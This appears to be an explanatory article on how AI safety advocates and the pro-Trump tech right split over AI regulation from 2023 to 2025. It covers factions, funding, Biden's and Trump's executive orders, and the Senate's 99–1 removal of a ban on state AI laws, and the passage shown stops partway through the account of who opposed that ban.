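# The Political Realignment of AI Safety Advocates Against the Tech Right After 2024

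## Who were the AI safety advocates, and where did they stand politically before 2025?

AI safety advocates are people and groups whose main concern is that advanced artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe or escape human control. The movement developed in the United States after 2000 among programmers, philosophers and technology donors. For most of its history it belonged to no political party, and its members preferred to persuade experts, officials and AI companies. This changed after the 2024 election, when a powerful part of Silicon Valley joined President Donald Trump's coalition and fought AI regulation, while AI safety advocates found new partners among labor unions, progressives, child-safety campaigners, state legislators and conservatives who distrust large technology companies. Together they helped defeat a federal ban on state AI laws, which the Senate struck from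 a budget bill by 99 to 1 in July 2025, and they continued to fight over AI regulation in the midterm elections of November 2026.

### Five camps

In May 2023, several hundred AI safety advocates signed a one-sentence statement that sums up what they believe: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority," on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. The statement appears in the *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that funds research and lobbies on the subject. Two older groups are the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on the most powerful systems, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky wants development to stop altogether. Yudkowsky's circle has long disagreed with the movement's larger donors, who prefer to work with companies such as Anthropic.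 Anthropic is a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable AI models, and many of its staff come from the movement.

AI ethics advocates focus on harm that is already happening, such as discrimination, surveillance and automated decisions that nobody answers for. Leading figures include Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and Margaret Mitchell, who wrote a well-known 2021 paper on the dangers of language models. In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, they called these harms "real and present" and attributed them to the people and corporations that deploy the systems. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell said that ignoring these harms is "a privilege that some of us don't have".

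The tech right consists of technology investors, founders and officials who back the Trump coalition and want fast AI development with little regulation. Its best-known text, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023), predates the coalition. In it, Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", since AI could prevent deaths from disease, car crashes and pandemics. He listed "existential risk", "trust and safety" and "tech ethics" among the names for what he described as a sixty-year campaign against technology, but said his enemies were bad ideas, not bad people. He also wrote that techno-optimists are not necessarily left-wing or right-wing. David Sacks, another investor, later ran AI policy in Trump's White House. The American Conservative's *How AI Is Splitting the Right* describes the tech right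 as the smallest of the right's camps on AI but enormously influential, and reports that many of its members think any constraint could make the United States lose a race with China.

Populist conservatives put family, faith, workers or states' rights first. Prominent examples are Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri and the broadcaster Steve Bannon, who warns of "technofeudalism", the rule of ordinary Americans by wealthy technology owners. The American Conservative describes many populist conservatives as drawing on Christian social thought and the memory of what globalization did to factory towns. They worry about children using chatbots, about jobs, and about the power of a small elite that voters can't remove. Some more conventional Republicans, such as Governors Ron DeSantis of Florida and Spencer Cox of Utah, share many of these concerns.

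The AI populists, mostly on the left, arrived last. Kate Gage, who directs the Higher Ground Institute, a political technology nonprofit, describes them in the edition of her guide *AI Factions* from before the 2026 elections. She writes that they start by asking "who has power?", while the other camps ask what AI is. AI populists believe that most people are open to the technology but object to the oligarchy, corruption and harm to the climate that come with it. They treat surveillance, deepfakes and job loss both as real grievances and as a way to organize people around larger demands about wealth. Their groups include Guardrails Alliance, which draws on technology workers and teachers' unions, and Tomorrow Together, which a veteran of Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign helps lead.

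All five camps use the word "safety" or a similar term, but they mean different things by it, so a coalition can agree on a slogan long before it agrees on a bill. In Gage's glossary, AI safety advocates use the word to mean preventing extinction, AI ethics advocates to mean protection from bias and discrimination, and populist conservatives to mean the safety of children. The tech right suspects it is a cover for regulatory capture, in which established firms shape rules to keep out competitors. AI populists talk more readily of "accountability", by which they mean antitrust cases and subpoenas, while an AI safety advocate who asks for accountability usually means tests of a model's dangerous abilities.

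The labels describe tendencies, and not everyone fits just one. The post-election edition of *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) also includes a sixth group, the pragmatists, who shape the text of bills and stay out of campaigns.

### Shared origins

AI safety advocates and the tech right started in the same place and, for a time, shared some of the same funders. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, according to a grant report by Open Philanthropy. MIRI's *Top Contributors* page credits the foundation of the investor Peter Thiel, later a close Trump ally, with $1,627,000, by far the largest sum from any donor on its list of past supporters. In January 2015, Elon Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial, as Galef (2015) announced in *Elon Musk donates $10M to our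 research program*. Eleven months later Musk co-founded OpenAI, then a nonprofit. Its launch announcement (OpenAI, 2015) named Musk and Sam Altman as co-chairs and listed Musk and Thiel among the funders who had together committed $1 billion. The Musk Foundation was still the Future of Life Institute's largest listed donor in 2021, at about $4.2 million, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*.

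These people all believed, as few others did in 2015, that machines might one day match or exceed human intelligence and that the outcome would matter enormously. Andreessen's manifesto, which refers to an "intelligence takeoff", rests on much the same forecast. The gifts are weak evidence of shared politics, because they mostly paid for research, which required nothing from the state. Once AI safety advocates wanted governments to slow or supervise the companies, this shared belief mattered much less. Thiel broke with the advocates most theatrically. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Peter Thiel warns the Antichrist and apocalypse are linked*, reports leaked lectures in which Thiel described the modern Antichrist as a "Luddite who wants to stop all science" and gave as examples the climate activist Greta Thunberg and Yudkowsky, whose institute Thiel's foundation had supported.

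### The inside strategy of 2023

ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and within months AI safety advocates had an audience in Washington, which they addressed as experts. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The letter collected more than 31,000 signatures, but no lab stopped. The extinction statement followed in May. It proposed no policy, which probably explains who was willing to sign it. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, counted more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers among the signatories. Altman signed, as did Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, but the leaders of Meta did not.

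Besides the letters, AI safety advocates made a quieter effort to place staff in Congress. Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, published in October 2023, is the fullest account. Open Philanthropy, a foundation financed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, set aside nearly $3 million in 2022 for the first fellows of what became the Horizon Institute for Public Service. A 1970 law lets nonprofits pay the salaries of people working in congressional offices and federal agencies, and more than a dozen fellows took such posts or joined think tanks. The three senators who led on AI legislation under Majority Leader Chuck Schumer each had a fellow working on AI or biosecurity. So did Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was preparing a plan with Hawley to require licenses for advanced AI work. Open Philanthropy also gave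 $97 million in two grants to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and more than $15 million in 2023 to the RAND Corporation. In April 2023 a RAND researcher, Jeff Alstott, emailed a licensing proposal to several members of the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organizations set up by the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar. He wrote that about 40 congressional staffers of both parties had already received it, and asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet.

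Fortune (2023) called this influence covert, but the people involved disputed that. Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, told Politico that the program pursued no policy goals and did not screen applicants for their views on long-term risk. Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesman, said that many of its grantees did not share its concerns about catastrophe. Both noted that other organizations, including the American Association for the Advancement of Science, also pay for congressional fellows. The documented grants and placements establish access but not control, and Congress never passed the licensing plan.

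A more lasting dispute was over who would gain from such a plan. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, argued that only a few companies could meet licensing requirements, so licenses would entrench OpenAI and Anthropic, both of which had financial and personal ties to Open Philanthropy. Levine answered that the rules would put costs on exactly those companies and spare smaller firms that build less dangerous systems. The companies disagreed about licensing. Altman had urged Congress to adopt it, while Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark opposed it because it "looks like picking winners". Raji's objection came from the AI ethics side, and the tech right would later make nearly the same one to argue for fewer rules.

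Meanwhile, the White House went directly to the companies, and in July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI accepted voluntary commitments. They promised new security testing, protection for model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), watermarks on AI-generated sound and images, and public reports on what their systems could and could not do, according to a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023). PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements* (2023) reported that some of the promises involved third-party oversight. No law required the companies to keep these promises. In its fact sheet, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, the White House said it would develop an executive order and pursue bipartisan legislation.

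President Joe Biden signed his executive order on AI, number 14110, on October 30, 2023. Its strongest provision used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that gives presidents powers over industry. Any company training a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations had to tell the government about the training, how it protected the model's weights, and the results of its red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do harm. The threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report them too. The order gave no agency the power to license a model or block its release.

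Much of the rest of Biden's executive order addressed other groups' concerns. Biden told agencies to write guidance against algorithmic discrimination in housing, federal benefits and federal contracting, to draw up principles for employers who use AI on their workers, and to find ways of labeling synthetic media. AI safety advocates had won their reporting rule as part of a broader Democratic program. Congress had not put the rule into law, and Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office.

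### Why they wanted no party

That outcome was close to what the movement's own strategists feared. In May 2024 Jeffrey Heninger, a researcher who had studied how environmentalism became a Democratic cause, drew lessons for other movements in AI Impacts' *Advice for Activists from the History of Environmentalism*. He argued that partisanship had made environmental laws harder to pass and caused policy to swing with each new president, without making environmentalism more popular. He also thought it could have been avoided, because it resulted from particular people's choices about allies.

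*Preventing AI Safety Politicization* is an essay written in 2025 or later for the effective altruism community, a philanthropic movement that tries to do the most good by evidence and calculation and that supplied much of AI safety's money and staff. The essay argues that policy changes gradually while an issue stays with a small circle of experts and officials, but abruptly once the parties take it up. It cites gun control, which was largely a matter of crime prevention until the National Rifle Association changed course in 1977, and the protection of the ozone layer, which stayed out of party politics partly because industry helped craft the solution. Based on these cases, it recommends settling standards among experts and AI labs before politicians take sides, and keeping a neutral distance from AI ethics, which Republicans associate with the left.

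Cooperation also appealed to advocates because the companies held technical knowledge that few congressional staff could check, and could adopt a safety practice immediately, without a vote. Moskovitz, an early investor in Anthropic, told Politico that he invested to promote safety, the same reason he gave money away, and would return any gains to philanthropy. Cooperation had critics inside the movement. A commenter in *Politico article on Open Phil Horizon Fellowship and EA*, a forum discussion, cited the activist Holly Elmore's view that many funders would not pay for public campaigns for a pause because they feared losing influence. This is an opponent's account of the funders' motives, but it is consistent with where the money went. Because little of it went to public campaigns, AI safety advocates had few organized voters to call on when the companies and the White House turned away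 from regulation.

### Preemption and super PACs

Congress passed no general law on AI in 2023 or 2024, so states began to write their own, and the main fight became one over preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same matter. Some federal laws set only a minimum standard, which lawyers call a floor. The Fair Labor Standards Act, for example, sets a national minimum wage of $7.25 an hour but lets states require more, as most do. Other laws bar state rules entirely. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 forbids states to regulate airlines' prices, routes or services, and Congress removed most federal control of fares at the same time. A preemption law can therefore remove state rules without replacing them with federal ones. Its drafters can also exempt certain state laws, such as those protecting children, and this exemption is called a carve-out.

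An ordinary political action committee (PAC) can give a candidate for Congress at most $5,000 per election. A super PAC, a form that dates from court rulings in 2010, can raise and spend unlimited sums from individuals, companies and unions, as long as it doesn't contribute to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. In practice, super PACs buy advertisements for or against candidates. They must name their donors, but those donors can include nonprofits that keep their own donors secret. Two rival super PAC networks appeared in 2025. According to Gage, Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz each gave $25 million to the Leading the Future network, which supports light federal rules and preemption, and Anthropic gave $40 million to the nonprofit at the center of the Public First network, which supports binding safeguards.

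## Why did part of Silicon Valley move right, and why did it turn on AI safety?

Andreessen, whose money helped start the Leading the Future network, was a Democrat for most of his career. He supported Bill Clinton, Al Gore, John Kerry and Barack Obama, switched to Mitt Romney in 2012, and backed Hillary Clinton in 2016. In an interview with Stanford's Hoover Institution, he described an unwritten "deal" between Democrats and technology founders, in which a founder could get rich, give the money to charity, and expect support from the press and the government. He thinks the deal began to break down in 2013, when young employees of social media companies became politically active and the companies began to write rules on hate speech and misinformation. Few people in Washington were thinking about AI then, so his discontent with Democrats must have begun over other issues.

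### Two weeks in July 2024

Andreessen endorsed no candidate in the manifesto he published in October 2023, two weeks before Biden signed the executive order on AI. That December his partner Ben Horowitz announced that their firm would start giving money to "techno-optimist" politicians. By July 2024 the firm had given nearly $50 million to political committees, according to *The "Little Tech Agenda" is Just Self-Serving Nonsense* (Karpf, 2024). Most of that went to Fairshake, the crypto industry's main super PAC, which spent against two Democratic representatives in their primaries, $10 million against Katie Porter and $2 million against Jamaal Bowman.

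The open break took less than two weeks. On July 5, 2024, Andreessen and Horowitz (2024), in *The Little Tech Agenda*, called bad government policy the biggest threat to "Little Tech", their name for startups, and promised to support or oppose politicians on that issue alone, whatever their party. Three days later the Republican Party (2024) adopted a platform that promised to repeal "Joe Biden's dangerous Executive Order" on AI and replace it with AI development "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing". It also promised to end the Democrats' "Crypto crackdown". On July 13, shortly after a gunman wounded Trump at a rally in Pennsylvania, Elon Musk endorsed him. Andreessen and Horowitz endorsed him on a podcast on July 16, according to Hetzner (2024), in *Andreessen Horowitz founders endorse Trump*.

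Musk's endorsement of Trump is hard to read as opposition to AI safety. He had signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause, and later in the summer of 2024 he supported SB 1047, a California bill to regulate the most powerful AI models. Fortune (2024) treated that support as a reason to be unsure what Trump would do. Musk's complaint about AI was that liberal companies were building their own opinions into it.

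### How much AI mattered

Andreessen and Horowitz had several complaints about Biden, most of which had nothing to do with AI. The oldest concerned crypto. Andreessen said that regulators refused to define the rules, then sued companies for breaking them or sent formal warnings of a lawsuit, and that a warning alone could ruin a young company. He also accused agencies of pressing banks to close founders' accounts. Hetzner pointed out that the two men didn't mention the fraud at the crypto exchange FTX or venture capital firms' role in the run on Silicon Valley Bank, both of which gave regulators reasons to look harder.

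Biden's Treasury had also proposed a 25 percent tax on unrealized capital gains, the rise in value of assets their owner hasn't sold, with a threshold of $100 million. Andreessen argued that a founder whose company rose in value on paper would owe the tax in cash and have to keep selling pieces of the company to pay it. He said few people would found a startup on those terms and venture capital would end.

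The founders also objected that regulators blocked large companies from buying startups. This conflicts somewhat with their attacks on large companies, but a sale is one of the main ways startup investors make money.

They feared that Biden's AI order would hand the field to a few big firms. "They're going to enshrine basically an OPEC of AI," Andreessen said, referring to the oil producers' cartel.

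Andreessen and Horowitz have differed on which of these complaints was decisive. In the endorsement podcast, Andreessen called the tax proposal "the final straw". Horowitz was more worried about AI, and said that Europe's habit of restricting technologies before anyone knows their effects was "probably the most concerning thing for me". After the election, Andreessen emphasized AI more too. He told Bari Weiss that White House meetings about AI in May 2024 played a key role in his endorsement, according to TechCrunch's *Why Marc Andreessen was 'very scared' after meeting with the Biden administration* (2024). In January 2025 he told The New York Times that he and Horowitz had hoped the campaign against crypto would end, and that they went into politics once officials threatened to treat AI the same way. Mind Matters' *Marc Andreessen on how Silicon Valley culture is changing* reprints a long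 extract.

Their spending suggests that crypto came first. Fairshake received most of the firm's political money before the election. AI caught up only afterwards, when $50 million went to Leading the Future and another $47.5 million to Fairshake, according to New York Times figures cited by Common Dreams. AI was a real reason for the endorsement, but probably a smaller one in July 2024 than Andreessen's later interviews imply. When he explained his support for Trump, he called agencies' crackdown on crypto, an industry in which he had invested heavily, "the foreshadowing of what's gonna happen in AI", according to Weiss, a reporter at DL News.

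Andreessen's account of the May 2024 meetings is the weakest part of the story. He says senior White House staff told him that AI would belong to two or three large companies under direct government control, and that startups should not bother. By his account, when he asked how anyone could ban open-source AI, since it is only mathematics and code, they answered that the government had classified whole areas of physics in the nuclear era and could do it again. He called one version of this answer "verbatim", but worded it differently six months later. TechCrunch reported that Sam Altman disputed his description of the administration's AI meetings. Biden's order gave officials no such power. Officials may have spoken more loosely in private than they wrote, and someone who had just been through the crypto fight had reason to take such talk seriously.

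Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* offers a less flattering explanation, that the founders wanted access. In the endorsement podcast, they complained at length that they could not get a meeting with Biden, and that Gary Gensler, the Securities and Exchange Commission chair who led the crypto cases, had ignored at least half a dozen requests. They had met Biden's chief of staff, national security adviser and commerce secretary, but Trump met them in person.

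Concern about censorship explains more of the hostility to AI safety advocates, few of whom had any views on crypto or capital gains. Andreessen told the Times that Democrats wanted AI under government control so that it would produce no hate speech or misinformation. In The Free Press' *Marc Andreessen on AI, Tech, Censorship, and Dining with Trump*, he said that censorship of AI would be "a million times more dangerous" than censorship of social media. To him, a rule meant to stop an AI model from helping someone build a weapon looked much like one meant to stop it from expressing the wrong opinion, since both would let officials decide what a model may say. Biden's order made the two easier to confuse because it included both the reporting rule that AI safety advocates wanted and guidance on discrimination.

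### From promise to policy

Trump repealed Biden's order on January 20, 2025, and agencies froze the work they had begun under it. Three days later he signed a replacement, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025), and told his staff to draw up an action plan. Eric Gastfriend, who directed Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that lobbies for AI safeguards, told Fortune (2025) that the new order was "a placeholder" but that Trump had made clear his top priority was to out-innovate the rest of the world.

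The people who would write the plan came largely from venture capital. Sacks, who also co-hosted the *All-In* podcast, became the president's adviser on AI and crypto. Sriram Krishnan, a former partner at Andreessen Horowitz, became a senior adviser on AI. Andreessen spent about half his time after the election at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida home. He later joined the president's council of science advisers, according to CSIS's *Beyond P(doom)*.

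Vice President JD Vance, a former technology investor, explained the new policy to other governments at a summit in Paris on February 11, 2025. The first summit in the series, in Britain in 2023, had been about AI safety. Vance (2025), in *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" instead. He promised that American technology would remain the world standard, that his government would resist excessive regulation and ideological bias, and that AI would create jobs and "never replace human beings". In terms familiar to Andreessen and Horowitz, he also promised a level playing field for "big tech, little tech" and everyone else. AI safety advocates remember his dismissal of "hand-wringing about safety", which The Spectator put at the head of its transcript, *JD Vance's full speech on AI and the EU*.

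The White House released *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) on July 23, three weeks after the Senate voted down the federal ban on state AI laws. Silicon Valley figures came to Washington for the launch, which Goldman (2025), in *Silicon Valley's elite descend on D.C. to celebrate Trump's AI Action Plan*, called a "surreal fusion of podcast and policy". Sacks signed the plan along with Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, and Marco Rubio, then acting national security adviser. They told agencies to find and repeal rules that slow AI down, and to review the Federal Trade Commission's Biden-era investigations for theories of liability that burden AI companies. They told the Commerce Department to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the government's guide to managing AI risk. Agencies that fund AI were to consider each state's "AI regulatory climate" and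 give less where state rules might make the funding less effective.

Parts of the same plan could have come from an AI safety group. It acknowledged that "the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood", and that engineers often can't explain why a model produced a particular output. It proposed a research program on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and on ways to control AI systems. It also called for the government to test frontier models for national security risks, spend more on biosecurity, and enforce chip export limits more strictly. The Institute for Law & AI, which researches the legal side of AI risk, was "particularly excited" about the testing and interpretability sections. Americans for Responsible Innovation saw much of the plan as part of an emerging consensus between the parties, though it criticized the threat to state funding.

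The speeches were more hostile to AI safety than the plan was. Trump's officials would pay for safety research and test models themselves, but they did not want to put new legal duties on the companies. This was a serious loss for AI safety advocates because the order Trump had repealed contained the only federal rule requiring frontier developers to hand over their test results.

### The case against regulation

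The tech right's main argument is about China. The White House said that whoever has the largest AI industry will set the world's standards and gain the military advantage. On this view, any rule that slows American companies helps China reach a position most Americans would not want it to have. AI safety advocates in Washington mostly accept the rivalry and argue that safety helps win it. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025) asked the administration to keep the AI Safety Institute, a testing office set up under Biden, because it could warn the White House about models with dangerous biological or cyber capabilities and could examine foreign models too. The administration kept it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Advocates such as Yudkowsky go further and think that a race to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability at nearly every intellectual task, will end with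 nobody in control of it, and that it would matter little which country got there first. The two sides disagree mainly about that forecast, since a lead of a few months is worth a great deal if AI is a powerful but ordinary technology.

Another reason is the cost of complying with 50 different sets of state rules, since a large company can hire lawyers in every state but a startup with ten employees can't. Vance made a similar point in Paris about Europe's privacy law, the GDPR, which he said forces small firms to pay endless compliance costs or risk huge fines, so some block European users. *Trump Administration Releases Sweeping AI Action Plan*, a summary by Meyer, Newby and colleagues at the law firm Fenwick, describes the plan's clause on state funding as meant to discourage such a patchwork. The plan also states that Washington should not interfere with "prudent" state laws, but doesn't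 specify which laws qualify. AI safety advocates reply that states are acting because Congress hasn't, and that they would welcome a single national standard. Americans for Responsible Innovation also warned, correctly as it turned out, that punishing states would alienate Republicans who value state autonomy.

The tech right also argues that regulation protects the companies it is supposed to restrain. In *The Little Tech Agenda*, Andreessen and Horowitz described a cycle in which a startup grows large, enters politics, and gets laws passed that no new competitor can afford to follow. Sacks later made this charge against Anthropic. AI safety advocates reply, as Open Philanthropy's spokesman did to Raji, that their rules spare smaller firms. The investor Reid Hoffman took their side in late 2023, calling himself a "95%-98% supporter" of Biden's order and saying startups were "not being impeded",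 according to Newcomer's *Two Titans on the Future of AI*. But Hoffman was a clear example of what Andreessen was complaining about, because he was on Microsoft's board and the part of the order he disliked was the idea that the Federal Trade Commission should watch the AI industry for anticompetitive conduct. Andreessen was not disinterested either, since his firm owned a stake in OpenAI.

Finally, many on the tech right doubt that AI will cause a catastrophe, and think fear of one has done more harm than the technology is likely to do. Andreessen's favorite example in the manifesto is nuclear power. He believes that precaution kept the world from building reactors that would have supplied almost unlimited clean energy, and calls this "perhaps the most catastrophic mistake in Western society in my lifetime". Martin Casado, a partner at his firm, was milder at a Fortune conference in December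 2024. He said new rules for AI might be worthwhile, but they would depart from 30 or 40 years of technology policy, so their supporters should have to justify them. Dawn Song, a Berkeley computer scientist who spoke with him, also thought that many proposals were rushed, but she asked for more openness about how companies build models and better monitoring of harm after release.

AI safety advocates answer that a reactor accident is terrible but limited, while an AI system that escapes human control, or helps someone make a pandemic virus, might leave no chance to learn from the mistake. They can also quote the Trump administration, which warned in its own plan that the most powerful models "may pose novel national security risks in the near future".

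Thiel took the tech right's doubts furthest in his 2025 lectures on the Antichrist. He used theology to make a political argument that talk of the end of the world could frighten people into accepting a world government, which he fears more than he fears AI. Few others on the tech right express their doubts in these terms.

### Owners and employees

On July 17, 2024, the day after Andreessen and Horowitz endorsed Trump, Sacks posted a list of technology figures who had also endorsed him and added, "Come on in, the water's warm" (reproduced in Fortune, 2024). The list included Musk, Thiel and the Winklevoss twins, who run a crypto exchange, and nearly all the others on it were also founders or investors. Andreessen gave at least $4.5 million to pro-Trump super PACs during the campaign, according to The Free Press, and Musk gave more than $250 million to groups supporting Trump and other Republicans.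 Since then, Andreessen, Horowitz and their firm have given $12 million to MAGA Inc., Trump's super PAC.

These sums show how much a few rich people cared, but they are weak evidence of what the rest of the industry thought. The shift was partial even among investors. Hoffman stayed with the Democrats, and a group of venture capitalists organized for Kamala Harris. Employees, whom Andreessen blames for much of what he thinks went wrong in Silicon Valley when they are young, barely moved. Federal filings, which record each donor's employer, show that in 2024 employees of Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft gave far more to Harris's campaign than to Trump's. This political divide meant that a company's owners and its engineers could now want opposite things from Washington, and the AI populists behind Guardrails Alliance later recruited from the engineers.

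## How did the ban on state AI laws fail 99–1 in July 2025?

The tech right badly wanted freedom from state AI laws, and in May 2025 House Republicans tried to provide it with a moratorium that would have stopped states from enforcing those laws for ten years. The moratorium passed the House by a single vote, then survived a procedural review that even Vice President Vance had expected it to fail. On the morning of Monday, June 30, it seemed to have enough votes in the Senate. Before dawn the next day, 99 senators voted to remove it, including Ted Cruz of Texas, who had championed it.

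### From a think tank to the House

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, proposed the idea in May 2024 in *Getting AI Policy Right Through a Learning Period Moratorium*. He worried that more than 700 federal and state proposals would overburden AI companies with regulation. He wanted a "learning period" in which no government could require licenses for AI, set up a general AI regulator or add to a patchwork of state rules. Existing laws on civil rights, consumer protection and intellectual property would still apply. He cited as a precedent the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, which limited state taxes on internet access and online commerce. His plan would have restrained federal agencies as well as states, and he thought Congress would need to make exceptions for subjects such as education, insurance and law enforcement.

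AI companies asked for parts of the moratorium in early 2025, when the White House invited comments on its AI action plan. Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*, the most detailed account of the moratorium's origins, compares their requests. OpenAI wanted preemption along with a "purely voluntary" national framework. Google wanted a single national framework for frontier models, and Andreessen Horowitz wanted a law overriding state restrictions on model development. TechNet, a trade group whose members include OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, suggested a moratorium only on state laws about developing frontier models, and only until national standards existed. Microsoft and Anthropic did not mention preemption in their own submissions. Representative Jay Obernolte said in February that "we can't preempt something with nothing," though he later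 became a leading supporter of the moratorium in the House.

The House did almost exactly that. An unnamed tech lobbyist told Obsolete that the moratorium clause was a "fluke" that came from Andreessen Horowitz, and that the larger companies wanted it too but feared looking greedy. One anonymous source is thin evidence, but by June a lobbyist working for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft was pushing for the moratorium, according to a Financial Times report that Obsolete cites.

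Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, raised the idea at a hearing in May, where Sam Altman told him it was hard to imagine complying with 50 different sets of rules. On May 13 the House Energy and Commerce Committee approved it as part of Trump's tax and spending package, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. Fortune (2025) reported that week that the clause had outraged state governments and surprised people who followed the tech industry.

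The moratorium would have barred states and localities from enforcing, for ten years, any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. The Consumer Choice Center's *A federal regulatory moratorium on state AI rules* quotes the operative sentence in full and supports it. Before the final vote, House members made small changes, limiting the clause to systems "entered into interstate commerce" and exempting laws with criminal penalties, according to IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regulation heads to US Senate*. The House passed the whole package on May 22 by 215 to 214.

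The clause barred enforcement, so it would have suspended laws that states had already passed. The term "automated decision systems" also covered much more than chatbots. Public Citizen, a consumer group, counted more than 200 state laws that the moratorium would probably override. State attorneys general said the laws at risk included those against deepfakes, automated phone scams and rent-setting algorithms. If Congress had copied TechNet's narrower request, few of the people who worked on those laws would have had a reason to object.

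### A policy in a budget bill

Republicans used a budget bill because it could pass through reconciliation, a procedure that requires only a simple majority and lets the vice president break a tie. Most bills need the votes of 60 of the Senate's 100 members to end debate, and Republicans had 53. But the Byrd rule limits reconciliation bills to budgetary matters. The Senate parliamentarian, a nonpartisan adviser on the chamber's rules, decides whether each provision affects the budget enough to stay. Waiving budget rules takes 60 votes. On the night of the AI vote, 54 senators voted to waive them for an amendment creating a tax deduction for teachers and home educators, and the Congressional Record (2025) shows that the amendment failed.

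A ban on state laws hardly affects the federal budget, so Cruz made it a condition of federal funding. His committee's June 5 text tied it to a $42 billion program that helps states extend broadband to places without it. A state that kept enforcing its AI laws would lose access to the program. Cruz later tied the condition to $500 million in new money, and the parliamentarian accepted it on June 21. Jason Van Beek, who was a Senate aide for two decades and now lobbies for the Future of Life Institute, told Obsolete he was "shocked".

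Opponents quickly warned that the wording still put the whole $42 billion at risk. Their warnings led the parliamentarian to scrutinize it further, according to Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025). She reopened her decision on June 26 and ruled a day later that a narrower version could remain, News From The States reported.

| Version | Length | Effect on a state |
|---|---|---|
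| House bill, May 22 | 10 years | It could not enforce its AI laws. |
| Senate Commerce text, June 5 | 10 years | It had to stop enforcing them or lose access to the $42 billion broadband program. |
| Revised Senate text, late June | 10 years | It could refuse. If it took any of the new $500 million, it had to stop enforcing them, and it put its share of the $42 billion at risk. |
| Cruz–Blackburn compromise, June 29 | 5 years | The same choice, with conditional carve-outs for child safety and artists' voices and likenesses. |

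By the end, the "ban" was formally voluntary, since states could refuse federal broadband money and keep their AI laws. Many on the right wanted to stop California and New York from setting rules for the whole country, but rich states could most easily refuse the money. Obsolete points out that Montana and New York expected similar amounts from the broadband program, equal to 22 percent of Montana's state budget but only 0.3 percent of New York's. Rural, mostly Republican states would therefore have felt the most pressure to give up their laws. In many states, the governor alone could have accepted the deal and bound later governors to it.

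### Who objected

The first Republican objection to attract wide attention came from Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia. On June 3 she wrote on X that she was "adamantly OPPOSED" to the moratorium and had not known it was in the bill when she voted for it. She promised to vote no if the bill returned to the House with the moratorium intact. The House had passed the bill by one vote, so her threat mattered. In another post she said she would not vote for "the development of skynet," the computer that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films. Few other elected opponents expressed concerns so close to those of AI safety advocates.

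About 40 state attorneys general objected to the ban, though sources differ on the exact number. *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, a Senate Commerce Committee release from its senior Democrat, Maria Cantwell of Washington, gives 40. Obsolete gives the same number and describes them as a bipartisan coalition. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, the most prominent Republican opponent of the ban, gave 37 in *On AI, Congress Just Provided a Huge Win* (Blackburn, 2025). Neither senator explains the count. The higher number may include attorneys general from territories and the District of Columbia, who often sign such letters.

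Seventeen Republican governors objected to the ban, according to both Cantwell and Blackburn. Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, Trump's former press secretary, wrote their letter, which became public in late June. The governors supported the rest of the bill and Trump's "vision of American AI dominance", but not a clause that would take away states' power to protect their citizens. More than 260 state lawmakers also wrote to Congress, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Overwhelmingly Strikes AI Regulation Moratorium From Bill*.

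Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, wrote to her US senators, Cruz and John Cornyn, asking them to remove the clause. She told Woolf, in *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*, that Texas had just passed a law to protect children from certain uses of AI. If Congress suspended it, state lawmakers would have had to wait two years to respond, because the legislature meets only every other year. Paxton wanted Texas to remain a "light touch" state, but she did not want companies to "beta-test on our kids".

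Over 140 civil society groups, organized by the technology policy nonprofit Demand Progress, also opposed the moratorium, as did the advocacy arm of the conservative Heritage Foundation. Megan Garcia, a Florida mother suing a chatbot maker over her son's suicide, wrote to lawmakers in late June with other bereaved parents.

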